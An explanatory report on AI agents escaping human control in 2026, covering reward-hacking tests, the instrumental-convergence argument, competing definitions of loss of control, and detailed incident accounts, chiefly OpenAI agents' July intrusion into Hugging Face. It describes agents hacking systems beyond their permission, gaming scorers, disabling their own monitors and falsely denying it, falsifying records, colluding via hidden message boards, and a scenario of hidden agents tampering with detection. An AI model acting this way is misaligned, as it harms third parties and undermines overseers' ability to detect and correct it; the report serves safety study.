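Researchers can also look for reward hacking without deciding which actions count as cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 30 tasks, from a parser for a common data format to an entire operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, but hidden tests combined those features as a real user would. Every frontier agent scored close to the maximum on the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were lower, and the gap was larger for smaller models.

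Ordinary bugs probably explain some of that gap, but it still shows how far a perfect visible score can mislead. It also gives developers a partial answer to Maier and colleagues. Developers may be unable to calculate in advance when optimisation will start to do harm, but they can keep some tests out of training and watch for when the two scores diverge.

Rates of such behaviour can also fall sharply from one model to the next. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test using some of the hardest problems in ExploitGym, the cybersecurity evaluation that the company's agents were attempting in July. OpenAI planted a second copy of the answer in nearby infrastructure that was off limits. Reaching it was about as hard as solving one of the easier problems. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted copy in 55.4% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never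 did, and it solved the assigned problem honestly in 1.3% of runs.

OpenAI had not trained Astra on planted answers designed to match this test, but it had penalised cheating on other tasks, and that training seems to have carried over. However, Astra often wrote about whether the task was intentionally impossible, and it may have behaved better because it suspected a test. According to the card, two planted services provide limited evidence about other situations.

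### Why access is useful for almost any goal

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the more general argument that agents with very different goals will seek some of the same things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed this argument in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and in 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved mathematical results that support it.

1. An agent has a goal and chooses actions for their expected effect on that goal.
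2. For almost any goal, success is more likely if the agent has more access and resources and keeps running.
3. The agent can work this out and act on it.
4. Nothing else in its goals or training outweighs the advantage.
5. So the agent will tend to seek access, resources and its own continued operation, whatever its goal is.

A small example in the spirit of Turner's theorems shows why the claim about "almost any goal" is plausible. Suppose an agent can keep its present permissions, which allow it to bring about one final outcome, or acquire administrator access, which allows it to bring about any of nine others. Choose a goal at random by giving each of the ten outcomes a value drawn from the same distribution. Each outcome is equally likely to be the best, so acquiring access is the right choice for nine goals out of ten, even if the agent places no value on power itself. If access opened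 up 99 other outcomes, it would be right for 99 goals out of 100. The same reasoning favours staying on, because being switched off usually leaves an agent with very few outcomes.

The theorems concern idealised agents that always take the best action for their goal, and they treat goals as if drawn at random, which is not how developers choose them. Administrator access may well be of little use for the manager's goal. If the agent already has a 99% chance of finding the three receipts, extra access can add at most one percentage point, and a modest drawback or risk would outweigh that. On a task the agent cannot otherwise complete, even a small chance of success through extra access is an improvement.

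Training also does not necessarily produce a planner of this kind. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model does not actually maximise the objective its developers gave it, which makes it less safe to assume that the model relentlessly maximises anything. They still see a danger, because they argue that optimising for performance and autonomy will favour behaviour, including resistance to control, that keeps more high-scoring options open. Training could favour such behaviour even in a model that never makes a long-term plan. They acknowledge that critics dispute whether this tendency is inevitable.

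The events of July 2026 support a modest version of the argument. OpenAI reports that some agents stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to pursue access, information and credentials as broadly useful to the group. Nobody had given them the goal of collecting credentials, and this behaviour is close to what Omohundro predicted. But training had already rewarded the model behind most of the activity for out-of-bounds probing, and messages from other agents influenced what each one did. An agent can learn to seek access because doing so was rewarded before, without working out that access would help with almost any goal.

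### Whether a narrow task limits the means

An agent instructed to "finish the expenses sheet" has a goal but no guidance on whether it may search a colleague's mailbox for the receipts. A narrower instruction, such as "fill in the amount in row 212", does not resolve this, and a narrow goal can make matters worse if it leaves the agent fewer honest ways to succeed.

OpenAI simulated Astra's work on 54,218 coding tasks from OpenAI employees. In one routine task, an employee had asked for an investigation into duplicate notifications. Astra looked inside a running service's settings, found a secret key and used it to read Slack messages as that service, although nothing in the conversation explicitly permitted this. The monitor flagged behaviour of this severity or worse in 34 tasks, or about one in 1,600, compared with 73 tasks for GPT-5.6 Sol.

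Agents also do not reliably treat an obstacle as a prohibition. In another of OpenAI's tests, models doing office work ran into a barrier such as an "access denied" message. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol looked for a way round the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Most of these situations were low-stakes, and OpenAI ran them without its usual safeguards.

Telling an agent plainly what it may not do usually helps. Before Astra's release, AISI simulated difficult cybersecurity tasks in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. When the instructions did not mention the internet, Astra took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often considered that the setting might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to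 real systems, but the difference between them is large.

Other models have responded less well to such instructions. *Reward Hacking*, a digest of results from Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos Preview cheated on impossible coding problems 37.5% of the time, and 20.0% when the prompt told it not to. The rates for Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%. On impossible tasks that required operating a computer through its screen, Opus 4.6 cheated more often with the instruction (31.6%) than without it (24.0%).

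Giving an agent a narrow task therefore doesn't reliably limit the methods it uses. Explicit rules and better training make bad methods less likely, and restricting permissions can make some of them impossible. A manager who wants the agent to stay out of colleagues' mail should forbid it from reading the mail and also withhold the passwords. The manager should also let the agent report a missing receipt without counting that as a failure. OpenAI's agents rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task, even though 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

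## What counts as escaping human control

Suppose the expenses agent cannot find a receipt, so it searches a colleague's mailbox without permission and copies the missing amount into the sheet. The manager would have forbidden this, but can still read the record, undo the edit and switch the agent off. Whether the agent has escaped human control depends on which of these questions one has in mind:

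1. Did the system exceed its permission? The agent had permission to read the receipts folder but not the mailbox.
2. Did it pass a technical barrier? Guessing the mailbox's password would count, but opening a mailbox that has no password would not.
3. Did it go unnoticed? This depends on the people in charge as much as on the agent, since nobody will notice a search in a log that nobody reads.
4. Did it work against detection or correction? The agent might delete the record of its search, or put the amount back after the manager removes it.
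5. Did it prove impossible to stop? Somebody has to have tried and failed.

The answers can differ greatly within a single case. An agent might use access that was left unrestricted and go unnoticed for months, or break through a security barrier and set off an alarm within a minute.

An agent that types £41.26 instead of £42.16 has only made a mistake. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates cases in which a model fails at something people want from cases in which it succeeds at something they do not want. The typing error is the first kind, and the mailbox search is the second.

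If a clerk tells the agent to collect everyone's salaries, the clerk is misusing it. The agent is still under human control, though the wrong person is controlling it.

An ordinary security flaw exists whether or not an agent finds it. If the firm's mail server accepts any password, a human attacker could get in too, so the firm should fix it. But fixing the server does not explain why an agent whose task was to fill in three amounts was trying passwords.

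### Whether intention matters

A backup program might keep a spare copy of itself and its files on any office computer with room. If the person who installed it left and nobody else knew about it, over two years it could spread to every machine in the building and fill their disks. It would have escaped human control because nobody was watching it. The first technician to look would find it under its own name and delete it, although this might take a tedious week.

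An agent might search colleagues' mail only when the person who reviews its logs is on holiday. It would read perhaps six messages a year, so it would do much less damage than the backup program. But if the firm reviewed logs twice as often, it would catch the backup program sooner, while the agent might just wait for the next holiday.

Researchers can test for this difference without deciding whether the agent intends anything. They can vary only how closely somebody seems to be watching and see whether the behaviour changes. Bacteria do not intend to defeat an antibiotic, but the resistant ones survive and the drug stops working. Similarly, training that penalises only the cheating a grader can see might leave a model with habits that graders don't see. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, similarly defines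 deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about whether AI systems have subjective states.

So an agent can escape human control without intending to, and an investigator who looked only for plotting would miss the backup program. Intention, in the ordinary sense, matters more for choosing a remedy. A clearer instruction may be enough for an agent that misread the old one, but it will probably do little for an agent whose behaviour depends on who is watching.

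### How others define loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* sets a high bar. AI systems must be operating outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible". Only a yes to the question about stopping would meet this definition or come close. The report also distinguishes such scenarios from the unwanted behaviour of present systems. Such scenarios would require an AI system with the capabilities to undermine control, a propensity to use them that way, and a deployment that gave it the opportunity. In February 2026 the report judged that agents could not yet operate on their own for long enough. That judgement has quickly become dated because agents now complete much longer tasks, but the ability to do so is only one of the capabilities the report lists.

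*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts the same definition and bases its emergency plans on the difference between "extremely costly" and "impossible". Responders can plan for an extremely costly recovery, such as one that requires shutting down a data centre that hospitals rely on, but only prevention helps if recovery is impossible.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a situation with "no clear path to regaining control", and adds that people could cause it by deliberately releasing highly agentic systems. Such a system might be impossible to stop even though it had not exceeded anyone's permission.

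A bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal is at the other extreme. Its definition of loss of control, quoted in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), includes any system that "behaves contrary to its instruction". That would cover everyday office errors, such as an agent putting an amount in the wrong row.

Stix and colleagues instead propose a scale based on how severe an event is and how hard it is to interrupt. "Deviation" covers events that do some harm, but less economic damage than the level at which US agencies treat an event as national. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage and is difficult but possible to contain. "Strict" loss of control is permanent and ends in human extinction. The scale seems more useful than a single threshold because it lets people take a small event seriously without calling it a catastrophe.

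Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *Something Mysterious Is Happening*, takes a similar view of small events. She considers control lost when the operator can no longer prevent undesired outcomes or return the system to a safe state. She lists seven behaviours that could be early signs of this, including deception and the unauthorised acquisition of resources. Most of the five tests concern such signs, and a yes to one of those is a warning that falls well short of an actual loss of control.

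These definitions don't fit a slower kind of loss of control very well. Suppose the expenses agent works perfectly for ten years, and by then nobody at the firm remembers how to do the job. The agent has broken no rule and hidden nothing, but the firm can't switch it off without missing payroll. The *International AI Safety Report* calls this passive loss of control, in which people come to rely on AI too much for important functions, and treats it separately. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) make it central to their account in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, so people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They also discuss work by Kulveit and others on how economies, cultures and states could gradually stop serving human preferences as AI replaces human participation.

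The five tests would miss nearly all of this. They suit cases where an agent takes a specific action on a specific day, which are the kind companies and governments have disclosed so far.

### Five disclosures from 2026

In June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending when a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, blocked its access to some information. The agent got in anyway and retrieved public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, after a review of past runs, and emailed the agency responsible on 10 September. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the government's own systems had not detected the breach. OpenAI found no evidence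 that the agent had seen patient records, and in Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* the deputy prime minister calls the impact relatively minor.

From May, agents posted about 17,000 messages on DSEwiki, a long-dormant German site for software developers, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). They used it to share answers and tips on cheating in OpenAI's evaluations. The site's administrator took the pages for spam and deleted about 100 a day, while the agents created about 400. Gulf News' *AI agents found an abandoned corner of the internet* reports that the agents named some pages so that the administrator would reach them last, and that they replaced the front page nine times, with the administrator restoring it each time. The Nightingale Collective, a group of outside researchers, traced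 the posts to OpenAI and published its findings in September. OpenAI then confirmed the findings, but Nolan's *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (2026) reports that the company did not say when it had first known.

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own cybersecurity test runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which Claude models broke into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, which was false because of a misunderstanding with a contractor. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that one target was real and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then convinced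 itself that it was still in a simulation. A newer research model stopped when it concluded that its target was real. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

In July, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5 on cybersecurity challenges with internet access on and safeguards against cyber misuse off. The model proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project and invented people to press for its acceptance. The attempt failed. On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, then stopped all related evaluations. AISI knows of no real-world harm and is unsure how far the model recognised that it was dealing with real people, according to a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

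On 3 October, an OpenAI agent fixing a testing system switched off alerts meant for the company's security team. Someone had told it not to send messages on the workplace chat app, and it took this as permission. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not done so. OpenAI reported both cases itself. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* adds that the company had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring switched off.

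| Case | Exceeded permission | Passed a barrier | Went unnoticed | Worked against detection or correction | Impossible to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicare portal | Yes | Yes | For weeks | No sign of it | No |
| German wiki | Yes | None reported | Not by the administrator | Yes, against the administrator | No |
| Anthropic's tests | Arguable | Yes, the organisations' own | For up to three months | No sign of it | No |
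| UK test | Yes | Tried and failed | Monitoring flagged it | Deceived an outsider | No |
| OpenAI's monitors | Yes, perhaps through a misreading | No | Unclear | Yes, in effect | No |

Some entries in the last column are more reassuring than others. AISI's staff successfully stopped the evaluations, but nobody tried to stop the Medicare agent because nobody knew about it at the time.

Some of the other answers depend on whose control is meant. Anthropic's prompt did not limit where the models could look, so the models arguably did as Anthropic asked, even though they broke into systems without the owners' consent. The wiki's administrator could not keep up with the agents, but OpenAI could have switched them off. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that one group can be in control of a situation while another has lost control of it.

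The October cases are the hardest to classify. OpenAI is still trying to determine whether the agents were overzealous in following instructions or have a particular tendency to evade monitoring. One test would be to give agents many similar coding jobs and compare how often they remove a monitor with how often they remove equally dispensable code. If the rates were similar, carelessness would be the likelier explanation. Carelessness would not explain the false denial, though an agent might also have made a false denial because it had lost track of its own edits.

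### How common such cases are

By 16 October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents, the earliest from January. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that most took place in May or June and that OpenAI discovered or disclosed them only months later. METR's wider collection, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, contains 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against a user's intention. In 25 of them, the agent both overreached and deceived someone.

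These numbers give a poor estimate of how often such events happen. A single report can cover many events. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) describes one OpenAI report in which a model in training, on 27 occasions, wrote notes telling itself to disregard its normal constraints. It is also unclear what to divide the numbers by, since OpenAI's review covered billions of runs, most of which probably offered no opportunity for such behaviour.

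Rates differ widely between tests. Anthropic found six such runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. AISI ran its challenges 122 times with seven models and found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of the runs, or about one run in 12, which is nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. But AISI had deliberately left internet access on, while most of Anthropic's runs presumably had no open connection to misuse. The model also matters. Mythos 5 took 17 of AISI's 19 actions, as TechSpot reports, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

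METR's collection reflects which companies publish incidents. Of its 24 cases from public documents, 21 come from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. This probably shows that Anthropic writes longer system cards, and is not evidence that Claude misbehaves seven times as often as OpenAI's models. Another 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where staff picked the most interesting from more than 100 instances of cheating. Two more came anonymously from companies. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not disclose.

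AI companies have missed some incidents. Mint reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI's employees learned of their agents' malicious activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages, only after the Nightingale Collective had found it. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts in May and probed Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI replied that it had already disclosed the event of 13 May, though researchers thought the probing went beyond what its report described. Outsiders found these incidents without access to OpenAI's logs, so there are probably others still to be found.

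Most of these agents were also running with fewer safeguards than customers get. Anthropic believes the protections on its public models would have blocked what happened in its three incidents. The rates may therefore greatly overstate how often this happens in ordinary use, but harm is still possible there. The October agents were doing routine coding work, and METR believes most of its 24 public cases occurred during real use.

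METR's Frontier Risk Report, covering February and March 2026, examined a narrower question that this kind of evidence can answer better. METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and studied whether they could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the finding that agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a high-priority effort to shut it down.

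On the five tests, agents could probably have exceeded their permission and gone unnoticed for a while, but people could have stopped them. METR found that agents routinely deceived or overreached to complete hard tasks. It knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent had done anything egregious to gain long-term power, but it expected sturdier rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. Those months have passed, and most of OpenAI's 19 incidents happened after the period METR studied, so its conclusion that people could have stopped the agents needs checking against newer models.

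### What developers and critics make of them

Developers have mostly described these events as side effects of trying to finish a task. OpenAI attributes the Medicare breach to models that "attempted to look up answers" and took actions the company did not intend. Anthropic at first called its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were mistaken about where they were and pursued no goals of their own.

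Critics reply that this describes the problem without excusing it. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, argues that a model shows "the most classic alignment failure of all" when it gets round its restrictions to complete a task. Bengio blames training that rewarded successful cheating, and the training records OpenAI published after July support this.

Anthropic has since moved some way towards the critics' view. Its later investigation found two recurring faults in the models themselves, which it calls biased reasoning and recklessness. In the first, Claude disregarded or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. The second is a willingness to do harm in the narrow pursuit of a task. Anthropic's original explanation, that the models falsely believed their targets were not real, was always weakest for Opus 4.7, which carried on after recognising that its target was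 real.

The two sides also disagree about disclosure. OpenAI describes the Hugging Face intrusion as a "warning shot", but did not disclose the wiki incident until others reported it. In Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company argues that the wiki resembled misalignment it had already made public, and that AI developers have no clear standard for reporting such incidents. It has since published a voluntary framework. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that US transparency laws would not cover these events and that voluntary disclosure has limits. The EU's AI Act does require developers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents, within 15 days in most cases and two days in the worst. The European Commission confirmed receiving a report from OpenAI about the wiki, but would not say when.

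## The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026

The intrusion into Hugging Face is the best-documented case of AI agents escaping their developer's control. Over three days in July 2026, several hundred agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. That model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. The remaining agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol itself. OpenAI had switched off its usual filters for dangerous cyber requests to measure the models' full capabilities.

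Most of what outsiders know comes from two accounts published on 26 August: a technical report by OpenAI, and *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second describes what Wijk and Cotra, of METR, and Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, learned from the agents' messages and chains of thought. METR and Redwood Research are both AI safety organisations.

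### The test and the first notes

The benchmark, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent receives a piece of software with a known security flaw and has to use that flaw to break in and retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. An agent fails under the instructions if it gets the flag any other way. The agents worked in separate sandboxes with no direct internet access. They needed to install software, so OpenAI let them download packages from an internal server. Many sandboxes used the same credentials for that server.

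Agents had begun misusing this server in the spring, during ordinary training. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach. It tried and failed to get online through the package server, and incidentally left a file there. On 12 May, another agent needed a protein database file that was missing from its task, so it left a note on the server for other agents: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" In its chain of thought, it rated the chance of an answer as low.

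The next day, other agents found such notes and started leaving their own, and the server gradually became a message board. The agents used credentials OpenAI had given them, so they did not have to break through anything. Nobody had considered that agents might communicate through a package server.

### Missed warnings

By 26 May, agents had found a way through the server to the internet. Around the same time, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access. OpenAI now concedes that it should have responded sooner to early signs like these.

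On 26 June, agents working on ExploitGym gained administrator access to the server. The next day, a security tool raised an alert about scanning of the internal network. Responders traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run and recognised that the agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the rest of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

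This is probably the hardest of OpenAI's decisions to defend. OpenAI made it two weeks before the intrusion, when the responders had already correctly identified what the agents were doing. They may have tolerated the behaviour because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to act like a hacker, but the test did not include OpenAI's own network.

The agents kept using the server so heavily that it stopped working late on 4 July. On 5 July, responders found a user account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and other signs that someone had taken over the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, closed the route to administrator access and reported the flaw to the software's developer. They then rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for this response did not know about the board or did not understand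 its significance, although colleagues had identified it eight days earlier. The company resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

### The intrusion

Just after midnight on 8 July (all times here are UTC), agents were back on the internet by a different route, and later that day they set up new message boards on the rebuilt server. One became by far the most popular, with 53 agents posting 1,188 messages within three hours of its first message.

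Of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched, about 1,200 found the board, and by the end of 13 July they had posted over 70,000 messages and files. A few agents coordinated the others. Wijk and colleagues estimate that one of them sent about a tenth of all the work assignments on the board while it was active.

On 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials exposed on the internet and posted them on the board. Early on 11 July, an agent got one of Hugging Face's servers to disclose secret information, and at about 16:00 another agent ran its own commands there. Around 700 agents eventually took part in the attack. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

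In less than 13 hours, the agents went from running code in one place to having administrator-level control across several of Hugging Face's computing clusters. They ran code on 41 production servers, downloaded four private code repositories, and collected credentials for databases, cloud services and the staff messaging system. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction, which recovered about 17,600 separate actions the agents took between 9 and 13 July.

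At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all 11 that an analysis had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues do not know why, but suspect that something outside the agents ended their runs. Activity fell sharply, and on 13 July Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.

### Detection and containment

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion before OpenAI knew about it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributes the attack to an autonomous system of AI agents, but the company could not name the model behind it. It had found no tampering with public models or datasets. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

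By then some agents had turned back to OpenAI's own network. At 12:03 on 19 July, a security tool flagged unusual use of the package server's credentials, and at 17:37 responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs. In the five and a half hours between, agents read 956 stored secrets and gained control of the machine running the server. One of them solved its assigned task three minutes before the shutdown began.

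On 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after the attack, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created, disabled the 311 storage areas they had used for messages and blocked ExploitGym from running. It told the public on 21 July.

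Shutting down the models themselves took longer. By 23 July, staff reported that they had stopped all work using the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found another version still in light use.

### What the agents were after

Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of setting up the main board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the correct flag for any ExploitGym task without breaking into anything. They could have submitted these flags and received full marks, which makes it odd that they broke into Hugging Face. The natural assumption at first was that they had gone there to steal the answers.

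They held back because some of them had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent the next several days looking for ways to deceive a check that did not exist, and that search led to the attack. According to OpenAI, none of this improved their score.

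OpenAI and the outside investigators describe the agents' motive a little differently. In its technical report, OpenAI emphasises that agents were looking for solutions online. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It classified about 60% as mainly trying to learn how the scorer worked, and about 30% as mainly looking for solutions or records of other agents' attempts. Wijk and colleagues did not check these labels closely, and the two aims overlap, since a record of another agent's successful attempt might help with both.

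Many agents had no clear idea how Hugging Face would help. The first agent to run commands there, which became one of the main coordinators, reasoned that old logs might contain something new and that it had plenty of budget left.

### Four causes

OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to reward hacking, persistence on tasks that seemed impossible, unauthorised communication, and agents adopting goals from one another. The outside investigation did not examine training, but its findings from the message board fit this list fairly well.

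The agents were clearly reward hacking, since they were trying to pass the test without doing it, and OpenAI had already rewarded similar conduct during training. But reward hacking alone doesn't explain why so much of the trouble came from so few tasks. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved were 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as one that some model had solved.

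ExploitGym's creators think even more of the tasks, perhaps 30 to 40%, cannot be completed using the intended flaw. That would be at least 269 tasks, more than the 198 that nobody had solved. The figures may be compatible, because OpenAI's scorer checked only the flag, so a model that used a different flaw would still have passed.

Agents that spent more effort on a task were also more likely to end up on the board. OpenAI had given some of them far larger reasoning budgets than its customers can buy, and some ran for days. OpenAI had trained the research model to persist, which would have helped on a difficult but possible task.

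The communication seems to have come from training too. OpenAI teaches its models to divide up work through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without the tool improvised a substitute, and training reinforced this. OpenAI believes the habit carried over from the official tool. An agent that had learned to find other agents useful to talk to would have had good reason to look for them in July.

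Once the agents could communicate, they began to treat one another's messages as instructions. One agent paused after noting that its task did not authorise it to harm Hugging Face's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and carried on, although no one entitled to give permission had done so.

Agents also gave up their own chances of success for the group. Some experiments on the board were likely to ruin the task of the agent that ran them, so coordinators recruited agents that had little budget left or had already spoiled their own chances. One volunteer agreed to try something that might crash its sandbox, said it would report back, and sent no further messages. Others had to be persuaded. An agent with a very large budget hesitated to end its run for information it would never see, but agreed after reasoning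 that its own chances were probably close to zero.

Wijk and colleagues call this altruism. A more mundane explanation is that OpenAI had trained the model to cooperate with copies of itself, and it kept doing so where cooperation no longer served the task. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Agents that refused

Not all the agents went along with the attack. OpenAI quotes one that called it "clearly unethical" in its chain of thought and declined to join. Some took destructive steps of their own to stop the transfer of private data. Another agent asked the board for consent to send a polite email to the owner of a restricted dataset, using an account it had reached by hacking. A second agent vetoed this as social engineering, and the first obeyed, although both were working with hacked systems at the time.

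More than nine in ten of the agents already on the board joined the attack, so refusals must have been rare among them. Many of those that joined acknowledged in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One wrote that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part in the attack.

No agent told a human, and Wijk and colleagues found only three to six cases in about 1,300 transcripts where an agent considered it. Some of these agents decided reporting was not their job, and others saw no obvious way to do it and did not look for one.

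### How far to trust the investigation

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt worked at OpenAI's offices for six days over three visits, though they had originally agreed on two. On the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then invited them back and gave them a much fuller set. They discovered only on this last visit that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own records. Their report would have missed this finding, one of its most important, if OpenAI had not invited them back.

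The final set of transcripts was close to complete. They drew 100 messages from the board at random and could trace 99 to an agent whose transcript they had.

They had agreed to seven questions about the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly everything they read dated from 7 July or later. The agreement excluded the earlier training, the attack on OpenAI's own network after 13 July, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's response. The account of the missed warnings therefore comes almost entirely from OpenAI. Its admissions are probably true, because they are embarrassing, but nobody outside the company has checked whether it missed other warnings.

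OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the investigators' report, and it allowed them to quote only 30 passages of the agents' reasoning word for word. The investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions, except where they have marked a removal. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that they made some drafting choices partly because they did not want to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, but they stand by their conclusions.

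A more unusual weakness is that Wijk and colleagues could not read the transcripts themselves. Many ran to millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to search and summarise them. The model made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time, and it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, it did not make clear that an agent's deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was malicious. Wijk and colleagues did not catch it lying, but they are not confident that they would have noticed if it had. The counts of agents and messages are fairly safe from this problem, because simple text searches could find most of them, but the descriptions of motive are less safe.

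### The five tests

The agents exceeded their permission, and many of them recognised this. One reasoned that the user had authorised an attack on the target server but not on Hugging Face.

The agents bypassed several technical barriers at both companies. Some of the flaws they used were unknown even to the software's developers. They set up the original message board in May without bypassing a barrier, using access that OpenAI had given them.

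People at OpenAI noticed the agents in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, but did not realise how serious the activity was. OpenAI did not notice the attack on Hugging Face for more than a week, while Hugging Face detected it within days.

The agents did try to avoid detection. They often reasoned about how to get past automated security checks at both companies, and about 7% of the transcripts contain small falsifications. But their main target was the scorer they imagined. The investigators found only rare and weak signs of agents trying to hide from people, such as harmless-sounding descriptions attached to malicious changes.

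The evidence on how the agents responded to correction is more reassuring. When Hugging Face revoked its credentials, some agents simply noted that these no longer worked, and one decided to wait for the service to recover. But agents regained internet access within two days of OpenAI's repairs on 5 and 6 July, which had much the same effect as deliberately undoing the repairs. They were looking for a way to pass a test, and nothing suggests that undoing the repairs was itself their aim.

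The agents could be stopped, though not quickly. Something ended the coordinators' runs on 12 July, Hugging Face shut out the rest the next day, and OpenAI halted the tests once it decided to. OpenAI needed several hours to begin and more than a week to find every version of the model. The agents had not prepared for a shutdown, so this is little evidence about whether agents that had prepared could be stopped.

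The incident was not a loss of control as the *International AI Safety Report* defines it, because regaining control was neither impossible nor extremely costly. But it went further on the first four tests than any other incident disclosed in 2026.

### A warning of takeover, or bad security and hype

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, drew the most alarming conclusion. In a personal post, she compared the incident with the reward hacking known six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that its own work would pass. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from that behaviour to a full AI takeover. Platformer credits the post with renewing the debate about slowing AI development. One chapter of her interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel is titled "The clearest warning shot we might ever get".

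Cotra argues that another jump of the same size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceit could lead agents to try hard to maintain a hidden group of agents inside an AI company. She expects agents to be able to set up such a group within about six months of her post. In her scenario, the group could tamper with the systems meant to find it and recruit newer models as the company built them. If the company was also handing more of its work to AI, the group might gain control of the company's research, and later of whatever governments and armies had entrusted to the same models.

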